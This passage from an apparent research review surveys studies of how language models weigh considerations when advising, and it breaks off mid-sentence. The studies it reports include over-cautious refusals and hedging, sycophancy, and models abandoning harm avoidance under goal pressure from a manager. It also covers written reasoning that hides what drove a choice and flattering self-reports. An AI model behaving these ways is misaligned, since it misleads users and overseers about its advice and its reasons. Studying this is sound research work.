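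Simhi and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to apply caution too widely. In the cat experiments, at least part of the problem seems to start earlier. Versions of Qwen3.5 that had only been pretrained already tended to put the person or animal first. Later training mostly changed the model's explanations, which more often cited a general rule about protecting living beings.

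### Changing a single safety fact

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one fact changes a model's judgment. It uses 300 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair have the same task and proposed action, and differ only in one fact, which determines whether the action is safe. For example, a policy permits a file upload in one version and prohibits it in the other. When asked directly whether to block the action, six models were 53 to 73 percentage points more likely to block the unsafe version than the safe one.

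The kind of fact mattered a lot. An explicit rule against the action raised the blocking rate by 84 to 95 points, but the increase was only 31 to 47 points when the models had to infer that the action went beyond someone's consent or its permitted purpose or audience. Some of this gap may come from unclear cases, since 15 of the 120 pairs checked by two human reviewers did not get full approval from both. Still, someone asking for advice usually describes a situation without stating the rule that settles it.

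### Irrelevant traits that change a choice

Models can also make the opposite mistake and react to a fact that should make no difference, such as the order in which the same options appear. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated person's attitude to risk would affect unrelated choices in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They described someone as liking or avoiding risk, then asked which of two phone cases the person would use. The cases were equivalent except that one was vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter.

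If the prompt gives no color preference, it is reasonable to guess that a risk-taker likes bright colors. The researchers therefore added a version that stated that the person had no consistent leaning either way. The model could still favor one color, but the risk description should no longer affect how often it chose that color. For two options, their measure of the unwanted effect is

$$S = |P(\text{tangerine} \mid \text{likes risk}) - P(\text{tangerine} \mid \text{avoids risk})|.$$

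If the model picks tangerine 70% of the time for the risk-taker and 40% for the cautious person, $S$ is 0.30. The researchers counted anything above 0.15 as a failure.

Five open models failed in 38% to 76% of 477 test cases, even when the prompt said the person had no color preference. When the prompt gave the person a color preference, they failed in at most 3.6%. In similar tests, attitudes to waiting could affect choices of sounds and screen layouts. Two models, however, showed almost no effect when the choice was between equally vivid red and blue.

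An irrelevant detail can also distort a choice where risk does matter. In another experiment, simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt stated that the brochures' colors were random and that the investor had no color preference. When the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one, risk-takers were 95 percentage points more likely than cautious investors to choose the volatile fund. Swapping the colors cut the difference to 69.5 points. These figures are averages across five models, three of which showed large color effects and two of which showed almost none.

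These errors are hard to remove because the models use the same mechanism for relevant and irrelevant information. Ren and colleagues traced the unwanted effect to attention, which lets a network draw on earlier text. While the network compared the phone cases, it was attending to the description of the person's attitude to risk. Blocking this reduced the unwanted effect by 72% to 88%, but it also nearly eliminated the effect of risk attitude on questions where it was supposed to matter, leaving about 3% of the normal response on average. A definite color preference instead gives the model a reason strong enough to outweigh the risk description, but this can't help when the person has no preference.

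### Advice that follows the asker's wishes

A user's hopes are a special case because they can be relevant. Suppose the manufacturer would pay 5,000 to keep working with supplier A, whose owner is an old friend. The loss at which B becomes the better choice then rises from 375,000 to 437,500, so an adviser who switches from B to A when the loss is 400,000 is correctly using the manufacturer's weights. But the friendship doesn't change A's 10% chance of failing. Sycophantic advice changes that estimate, or leaves out an inconvenient consequence, because the user wants a particular answer. A tester can ask for the probability separately and check whether it changes when the user expresses a hope.

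*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. Human ratings, which developers use in training, also tended to favor answers that matched the user's views. The problem seems to extend to real advice and predictions, since Claude gave in to pushback in the relationship conversations and the policy forecasts became much worse after a prompt mentioned skeptical analysts.

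Sycophancy can be difficult to spot in a list of pros and cons, because two memos could contain the same considerations even if one of them simply supports what the boss wanted. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), which concerns sycophancy toward whoever a model reports to, distinguishes between mentioning a consideration and giving it weight. Coders record whether a model uses long-term value as a reason against an aggressive cut or raises it only to dismiss it.

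ManagerBench (Simhi et al.) found that pressure from the person in charge had a large effect. When the prompt included an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of avoiding harm to people fell from 56% to less than 1%. The rate fell from 44% to 9% for GPT-4o, from 87% to 76% for GPT-5 at high effort, and from 96% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instruction doesn't make the injuries any less likely or painful, though some change is understandable.

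Resisting the user can also be poor judgment. In the small strategy replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply with 75% of direct instructions to argue against its usual position, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition. A manager considering an unfashionable strategy may need to hear the best argument for it. Baldinger's investors changed their portfolios, so assistants don't always just affirm what users are already doing.

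### Newer models and longer reasoning

Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. In ManagerBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm to people 34% of the time and accepted damage to objects 48% of the time when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. Without the limit, the figures rose to 56% and 85%. Some of this gain may be artificial, because the limited version often failed to answer in the required format and the scoring counted unclear answers as wrong. GPT-5's results hardly changed between low and high reasoning effort.

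The experiments with people, animals and objects used 2026 models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, so Sol's 31% may not hold when it reasons for longer. Reasoning did not solve the problem for Qwen3.5-27B, which still put the person or animal first in 58% of the conversations analyzed. Those conversations used eight scenes chosen because models often do this.

Newer models seem better at resisting some kinds of pressure, as GPT-6 Astra did when challengers disputed its audit estimates. Irrelevant traits still affect the answers of several models from 2026. Ren and colleagues told eight models, including GPT-5.5, to limit where they applied a stated trait and to use an ordinary default elsewhere. This reduced the unwanted effects in all eight, but only three kept them very small throughout a ten-turn conversation while still responding properly to the trait where it mattered.

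## When a balanced list is the right answer

A model can consider every fact it has and still lack a basis for choosing, because the choice depends on what the user wants and the user hasn't said. In that case, a balanced list that explains what the choice depends on is better than a confident recommendation.

### Four proper responses

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, calls a question underdetermined when the information in it is compatible with more than one answer. In one example, a user asks whether a scholarship should go to student A, who has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, or student B, who has an average of 8.7 and severe need. Choosing A for better grades or B for greater need relies on a rule that nobody gave the model.

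Venugopal conjectures that an answer to such a question cannot simultaneously be decisive, follow from the given information, and avoid favoring an option without justification. This is almost automatically true under the paper's strict definitions, but the practical advice that follows is useful. Depending on the case, a model should answer directly, ask for the missing criterion, answer conditionally, or recommend something and state its assumptions. Venugopal also warns that "both options are equally good" is a claim the facts may not support, so it is not a safe neutral answer.

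Suppose someone asks whether to take a job that pays 11,000 more a year, after tax and travel costs, but adds an hour of commuting on each of 220 working days. The jobs are otherwise alike. The extra pay comes to 50 for each hour lost, so the right choice depends only on how much they value an hour of free time on a workday. They should take the new job if that hour is worth less than 50 to them and stay where they are if it's worth more.

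Venugopal's conditions for the four responses overlap because a question that states no criterion usually has several plausible criteria. The table separates the responses mainly by whether the person asking can reply.

| Response | When it is right | For the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | What the asker has said leaves one answer | The asker has mentioned valuing a free hour at 30, so they should take the job |
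| Ask | A missing preference decides the choice, and the asker can supply it | "Is a free hour worth more than 50 to you?" |
| Answer conditionally | The asker can't reply now, or needs time to think | "Take it if a free hour is worth less than 50 to you" |
| Recommend with stated assumptions | Someone must decide before the asker can reply | "Assuming that a free hour is worth about 30 to you, accept" |

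A list with "higher pay" on one side and "longer commute" on the other is accurate and balanced, but it leaves out the figure the asker needs, 50.

### When a question is worth asking

Questions cost time, and some can't change the answer. Suppose the adviser knows that half of the people who face this choice value a free hour at 30 and half at 80. Taking the job leaves the first group 4,400 a year better off and the second group 6,600 worse off. An adviser who can't ask should therefore tell everyone to stay, because taking the job loses 1,100 on average. An adviser who asks can send only the first group to the new job, for an average gain of 2,200. In general, if $w$ stands for the asker's values, the question is worth

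$$E_w\left[\max_a V_w(a)\right] - \max_a E_w\left[V_w(a)\right].$$

This is zero if the same option is best for every plausible $w$. If nobody values a free hour at more than 40, the adviser can just recommend the job.

The question also has to be one the asker can answer. For the scholarship, Venugopal suggests asking for a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on grades, with the rest on need. But the same weight can favor either student, depending on how grades and need are scored. Suppose a committee answers 0.7. If the better student on each measure scores 1 and the other scores 0, A wins. If A scores 0.95 on grades and 0.5 on need, and B scores 0.87 on grades and 1 on need, B wins. A committee could more easily say how large a gap in grades it would overlook for a student in severe need.

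### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People had judged the same cases in earlier studies. No medical rule settled the cases, so the answer depended on how much each patient trait should count.

In one experiment, the patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). People tended to put age first, but could still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other traits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

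A weighted sum can produce either pattern. With weights of 0.6 on age, 0.3 on drinking and 0.1 on health, the younger patient always wins. With 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, age beats either of the other traits alone but loses to both together. So the models that decided by one trait weren't necessarily inconsistent, but they gave that trait more weight than people did, and the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

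The researchers then added an option to flip a coin. People used it regularly across the cases, while most models almost never did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

A coin flip isn't always a sign of good judgment. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, that people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility for the result. A hospital would find it more useful for an adviser to name the principle at stake and ask which policy applies than to flip a coin.

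Dickerson and colleagues also found that 17% of people's choices went against the majority in a typical case, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's choices. But this compares many people with repeated runs of one model, and a single person who answered the same question 60 times might be just as consistent. The researchers reply that an organization would use one model repeatedly. That is a good reason to worry that one unstated rule would decide every case, but it doesn't show that the model was too confident in any particular case.

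### Hard choices and firm answers

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu ran a preregistered experiment on sacred values, meaning those that people are reluctant to trade away, such as human safety. In April 2025 they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B three kinds of choice, 15 times each. A "taboo" tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as worker safety against profit. A "routine" tradeoff involves only ordinary values, such as pay and commuting time. A "tragic" tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other, as when a company can afford to improve worker safety or its pollution controls, but not both. The models rated how difficult each decision was and marked their choice on a scale with a noncommittal midpoint.

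| Tradeoff | Average difficulty | Chose option 1 | Midpoint | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Routine | 4.93 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

In earlier studies, people split roughly evenly on tragic choices. The models rated these choices about as difficult as routine ones, but nearly always picked the same side. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears because the models express concern for a value and then reliably sacrifice it.

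That seems too harsh, since a surgeon can find it hard to choose between two patients and still choose by the same rule every time. The experiment also had only two tragic scenarios, and in both the models favored addressing the more immediate threat to human safety, which is a defensible rule. The order of the options may also have affected their choices, because even on routine choices, models that took a side picked option 1 in 26 of 29 trials. The more serious problem for a user is that the model may apply such a rule without mentioning it.

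Some choices may stay open even when the asker's values are known. Hubbard and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. If someone torn between becoming a lawyer or a musician saw the two careers as exactly equal, an extra 100 a year in pay for the lawyer would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. A weighted sum can't represent this, because the smallest improvement to one option breaks any tie. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimize several objectives cannot, by design, identify options that have no common measure. Asking the person for an exchange rate won't help with such a choice, because they don't have one. A full description of what each career would be like may be the best an adviser can offer.

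### How the form of the question changes the answer

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) asked models about policy disputes on which reasonable people and whole countries differ, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations or how the law should treat sex work. The models rarely declared neutrality, though one might expect it on these issues too. They were often incoherent, but where they did take a stance, they agreed with each other to a remarkable degree.

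The five-point scale in that study let a model support either side or declare indifference, but not answer "this depends on how you weigh safety against emissions". A model may therefore have been right to avoid the midpoint, since indifference is also a position. The incoherence is harder to excuse, although some of it could come from the format. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) finds that models' apparent lean toward yes or no on moral questions is not a change in moral judgment.

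Forced choices can make models appear to have preferences they would not otherwise express. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. A test with only two options would have recorded a preference in every one of those cases.

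The researchers also ranked the values by how the models chose in concrete dilemmas and compared the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to make every choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about the abstract values, because only its stronger preferences counted. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, since few definite choices remained.

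Those neutral answers don't show that the models recognized an open question. Some Mistral models were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, while Llama models mostly took sides in the same ones. A model that answers "depends" to everything responds no more to the details of the case than one that always recommends supplier B.

Models can avoid commitment in other ways when they write free-form answers. *D2VBench* (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas and matched their written answers to a set of possible actions. In a sample of 100 answers that matched none of the actions, the model passed the decision to an institution in 62%, for example by suggesting the police or a lawsuit, and gave advice too general to act on in 38%. Calling the police is sometimes the right advice, but general moral remarks don't help the user decide.

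### Cancer treatment

Medical guidelines supply the criterion that the kidney cases lack, so researchers can check whether a model commits at the right time. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. Of these, 1,586 came from American treatment guidelines and the rest from published cases. The models had to decide whether to proceed, send the patient down a different treatment path, or stop and request something specific, such as a genetic test.

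In 3.1% to 9.1% of the decisions, the correct next step appeared in a model's reasoning but wasn't its final answer. This happened most with cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus. Often the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the reasoning included the right one, but the final answer was a request for more information.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the opposite problem. They acted in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the other seven models. On the guideline questions, about 21% of their answers were unsafe or premature commitments, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. Neither scored higher overall.

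The researchers classified about 84% of the guideline questions as needing more information before acting. A model with perfect judgment would therefore have acted on roughly 16% of them, more often than the cautious models did and less often than the decisive ones. These figures are approximate, partly because the researchers included questions with several permitted treatments in the 84%, yet treated some requests for information on those questions as failures to commit.

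To get a question right, a model had to stop and also ask for the information the guideline required. On the 348 questions where a particular fact was missing, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a fully correct response only 24% of the time. The cautious models usually waited but often didn't ask for the required information, and a request for the wrong test loses time without bringing the doctor closer to a treatment.

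### Why models commit both too much and too little

Unfounded answers and needless hedging can both happen because a model can't tell an open question from a settled one. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have a definite answer. A model that can't tell which ones they are, and commits to an answer on 90% of each group, will give 45 unfounded answers and hedge needlessly 5 times. If its developer makes it more cautious, so that it commits on only 30%, it will give 15 unfounded answers and hedge needlessly 35 times, which is still 50 mistakes in total.

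More generally, let $d$ be the share of settled questions on which the model commits and $u$ the share of open ones. If its answers to the settled questions are correct, its error rate is

$$\frac{1 - (d - u)}{2}.$$

Only a wider gap between $d$ and $u$ lowers this. Changing how often the model commits may still be worthwhile if one mistake does more harm than the other, as when a premature cancer treatment is worse than an unnecessary test.

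In the oncology study, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for evidence 155 times and its successor 4 times. The successor also took 158 actions when the guideline required stopping, compared with 56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dickerson and colleagues moved models the other way, toward withholding a choice, by training four small ones on 3,960 decisions from 132 people. The models had never chosen to flip a coin before training, but they often did afterwards. But over 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

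*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested the distinction with matched questions, only some of which had an answer. For example, if someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to dates, that doesn't settle whether they would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. On questions like this, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it had only one item and the other had 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

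Offering "not enough information" as an option often, but not always, helped. When the questions gave only some of a person's preferences between pairs of items, the option helped Gemini recognize which questions those preferences left open, but Claude also began to choose it for questions they settled. Letting the models write and run programs didn't help with the bundles, because they built the same assumption into the code. Telling the models not to make assumptions didn't work reliably either.

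Under the strict scoring, an answer that stated its assumption still counted as wrong, even though it can be a proper response by Venugopal's standard. When Hosseini and colleagues counted these answers as correct, the gap between settled and open questions hardly changed.

A tester could use the same design for ordinary advice by writing two versions of the job offer, only one of which includes what a free hour is worth to the asker. To pass, a model would have to make a recommendation when that value is given and, when it is missing, either ask for it or give the threshold of 50.

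## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that moved its choice

Suppose a model recommends the new job and explains that the extra pay outweighs the longer commute. It may have picked that job for another reason, such as that the question mentioned it first. If a model writes pros and cons to fit a choice it made on other grounds, they aren't evidence that it weighed anything, even if they are all true. To check, a researcher has to find out what caused the choice without relying on the model's explanation.

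### Recovering weights from choices

One way to check a model's stated reasons is to infer from hundreds of similar choices how much weight it gives each factor, as Yamin and colleagues did for medical decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did the same for choices between two options with four attributes each, then compared the weights with the reasons the models gave.

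In their drug problems, the attributes are efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, and each is low, medium or high. Score these levels −1, 0 and 1, and let $d_f$ be option A's score on attribute $f$ minus option B's. The logistic formula for the probability $p$ that the model chooses A is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

The coefficient $\beta_f$ is the weight on attribute $f$, and $\beta_0$ measures any general leaning toward whichever option is labeled A. A program finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution, which is positive if it favors A and negative if it favors B. The driver is the attribute that contributes most toward the option the formula predicts.

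Here is an example with invented weights.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | Medium | High | −1 | −1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | High | Low | +2 | +1.8 |
| Durability | 0.5 | High | Medium | +1 | +0.5 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |

If $\beta_0$ is zero, the contributions add up to 1.1, and the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$, or about 75%. Safety is the driver. Efficacy has a larger weight, but it favors B. A model that chose A and named durability as its reason would be giving a real advantage of A, but one that counted much less than safety.

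### How often models named the driver

Freedman and Toni fitted the weights on 400 tradeoff problems and tested them on 100 new ones. Each problem appeared in three versions, about drugs, public policies and software. The researchers also varied the order of the options and attributes, and asked each question three times. They tested four models, each with less and more reasoning, for a total of eight settings. The models had to reply with an option and the single most important attribute, such as "A. Safety."

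The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems, compared with 69.2% for equal weights and 63.4% for counting which option was better on more attributes. The models often changed their choice when given the same problem again, either in a different order or unchanged, so a rule that predicts one fixed option per problem could have been right at most about 86% of the time. The weights therefore captured most of what was predictable.

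The models named the driver 61.0% of the time. The baseline for comparison should be higher than the 25% expected from guessing among four attributes, because only attributes that favor the predicted option can be its driver. If that option has only one advantage, a model that names an advantage of it is bound to be right.

Freedman and Toni don't give a chance rate, but we can estimate one by assuming that all levels were equally common and that the weights are similar. The predicted option then has one advantage in about 28% of problems, two in 56% and three in 16%. Picking one of its advantages at random would match the driver with probability

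$$0.28 \times 1 + 0.56 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.16 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.61.$$

The models' 61% is better than chance, since naming a random advantage of the chosen option would score about 49%. Always naming that option's most important advantage would score about 80%, so the models are a little over a third of the way from 49% to 80%. Both of these scores are limited by the 19.6% of cases in which the model chose the option that the formula did not predict, because no advantage of the chosen option can be the driver in those cases.

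The table averages each model's results over the three versions of the problems.

| Model | Choices predicted, less reasoning | Choices predicted, more reasoning | Driver named, less reasoning | Driver named, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

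With more reasoning, three of the four models more often named the factor that drove their choice, although their choices became slightly harder to predict. Ministral got worse on both measures, but its two reasoning settings are separately trained versions of the model.

In some of the mismatches, the two largest contributions to the model's choice were nearly equal. In the quarter of cases where they were closest, the model named something other than the largest 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

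Freedman and Toni also tested whether the drivers affected the choices. In three of the settings, they took 314 cases in which the model had named something other than the driver. Removing the driver from the description changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for removing the attribute the model had named. Some choices would have changed anyway if the model had been asked again, but that applies to both figures. So the fitted weights were a better guide to what affected the choice than the model's explanation was.

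In two control versions, the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the drug's packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named these attributes in at most 0.3% of their answers, and the irrelevant attribute was the driver of the choice in less than 2% of cases. The second result matters because a model could avoid naming label borders just by knowing what sounds like a good reason, even if they had affected its choice.

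In a separate conversation, the same models scored how decisive each difference between the options was, without choosing an option. The attribute with the highest score matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute the models named when they chose. This suggests that the models were naming what looked important in the problem, without any special knowledge of the choice they had just made.

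### Superficial belief

Freedman and Toni take the middle position that the models behave as if they had priorities among the attributes but can only partly put those priorities into words. The researchers call this "superficial belief", an idea that draws on the work of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends on how they tend to act, reason and feel, whatever mechanism produces those tendencies. He compares belief to a personality trait such as extraversion, which a person has if they reliably act and feel like an extravert, whatever their brain looks like.

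Schwitzgebel thinks conscious experience is part of belief, so he proposes a separate term, "belief*", for what a machine has when it shows the right patterns of behavior, whether or not it is conscious. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and doesn't drop it without new evidence. He judged that the models of early 2025 met this standard for some common knowledge but generally fell short. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt.

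By this standard, a model that believed* safety to be the most important attribute would both choose safer drugs and name safety when asked. A model that chooses safer drugs but names durability meets only part of the standard. Freedman and Toni therefore claim only a weak form of belief, limited to the kind of decision they tested.

### Models trained to hold known weights

Freedman and Toni had to estimate the weights they compared with the models' reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had more control because they trained the models to use weights they had set. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing an apartment or Thor choosing a refrigerator. Each kind of choice had five attributes with random weights from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o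 and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

The models learned to choose much as the characters would. In fresh conversations, Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models to imagine being each character and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Answers from versions without the training correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result.

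A correlation of 0.54 is far above chance but modest. A model that got the direction of a weight right (for example, whether Macbeth likes high ceilings) two thirds of the time would have roughly this correlation. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a fact about Macbeth, such as that he likes low ceilings, which they later recalled. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats this as an open question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) leans toward real introspection, partly because of another experiment. In it, researchers made a model seek risk by adding a learned adjustment to its activations, and they could still detect its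 awareness of the new tendency.

### Models predicting their own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know how they behave. They used nine evaluations, covering behavior such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back, then asked the model to predict these rates. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

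The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's behavior, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
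| Other models about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

If models had special knowledge of themselves, they should have predicted better when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general, but they did not. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful.

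Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but know little about their own tendencies. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models were, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. On some evaluations, models behave so similarly that there is little individual behavior to know about. But on two evaluations of whether agents follow policies, where models differed a great deal, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at only 0.11 and 0.22, and other models' answers predicted that behavior about as well.

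Questionnaires give a similar result. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing requests. The average correlation between their answers and human ratings of their behavior was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it much more guarded.

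### Why the results differ

The difference is partly due to what the models had to report. A weight on ceiling height affects each choice between apartments, so the network has to use it in some form every time it chooses. The rate at which a model gives in to pushback describes its behavior across many conversations, and the network doesn't compute that rate in any of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why training can teach a model to predict a property of a single response but not, in the same way, a tendency across many situations. When they trained four models on records of each model's own behavior, the models' predictions improved for that behavior but not broadly for others. The training also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

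A bias toward flattering self-descriptions also matters less for questions about apartments, because no answer about Macbeth's ceilings makes a model look better. Admitting that it would lie under pressure, however, makes it look worse.

The random weights also gave Plunkett's models distinctive preferences to report. Plunkett and colleagues tested another 100 characters whose weights they had not trained into the models. Even before the training on correct reports, the weights the models reported for these characters correlated at 0.46 and 0.40 with the weights behind their choices. But for these characters, the study didn't compare the reports with what another model would have said. Two models could agree on what Jean Valjean wants in a breakfast cereal, and choose accordingly, just by sharing common sense, so the correlations are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion.

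A manufacturer who asks a model how much weight it gives to reliability may learn something about its choices. But if the manufacturer asks whether the model would stand up to an insistent manager, the answer will mostly reflect what the model has learned about AI assistants in general, and will be somewhat flattering.

### Reasoning written before the answer

In reasoning mode, a model writes its reasons before its answer, so they can influence the choice. But they may leave out something that influenced the choice more.

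In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models by adding hints about the answer to the questions. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

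These experiments show that written reasoning can omit an important influence, but not that the steps the model did write had no effect. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, such studies measure which influences a model mentions unprompted, and a model might be able to report more if asked. Freedman and Toni's results suggest that reasoning can make the stated reason more accurate, since GPT-5-nano named the factor that drove its choice 63.5% of the time with more reasoning and 47.8% with less.

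The paired supplier cases can also test a stated reason. If a model gives the cost of a failed delivery as its reason for recommending B, but recommends B in both cases, that cost didn't determine its choice.

### How well people know their own reasons

People also give reasons that didn't affect their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

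In another of their studies, people read a file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. People then judged her and reported how much each detail had affected their judgments. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects for judgments of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible.

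A separate group who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports, and inaccurate for the same judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers were also relying on general theories about what affects people. They argued that a report shows real awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Blandfort and Pawar applied essentially the same test to models.

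Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. People report their reasons much more accurately for ordinary choices between options with several attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or movies and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. The correlations were only slightly lower without the people who had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. People were also more accurate about their own weights than observers who had seen all of their choices.

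These correlations are higher than those for Plunkett's models before practice at reporting, and two of the three are also higher than the models' correlations after practice. But the people had just made 100 choices and could remember them, whereas the models had to report their weights in a fresh conversation.

A person or model may weigh considerations without being able to report accurately which ones mattered. The details in the applicant's file affected how much people liked her, even though their reports of those effects were useless. Similarly, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning named the attribute that drove its choice about as often as if it had picked one of the chosen option's advantages at random, but its fitted weights predicted 82.6% of its choices. Its choices depended on the attributes in a regular way, so someone could examine the weights to judge whether they were sensible,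 which they could not have done from its explanations.

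## Whether models act on what they have worked out

A purchasing agent could write a correct analysis showing that supplier B is better, then order from supplier A. Researchers call this failure to act on one's own correct judgment the "knowing-doing gap."

### Choosing between buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what models work out and what they do, using a bandit task. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own hidden average. Pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far is reasonable, but a different one might have a higher average.

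The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a simple version, button $i$ gets the score

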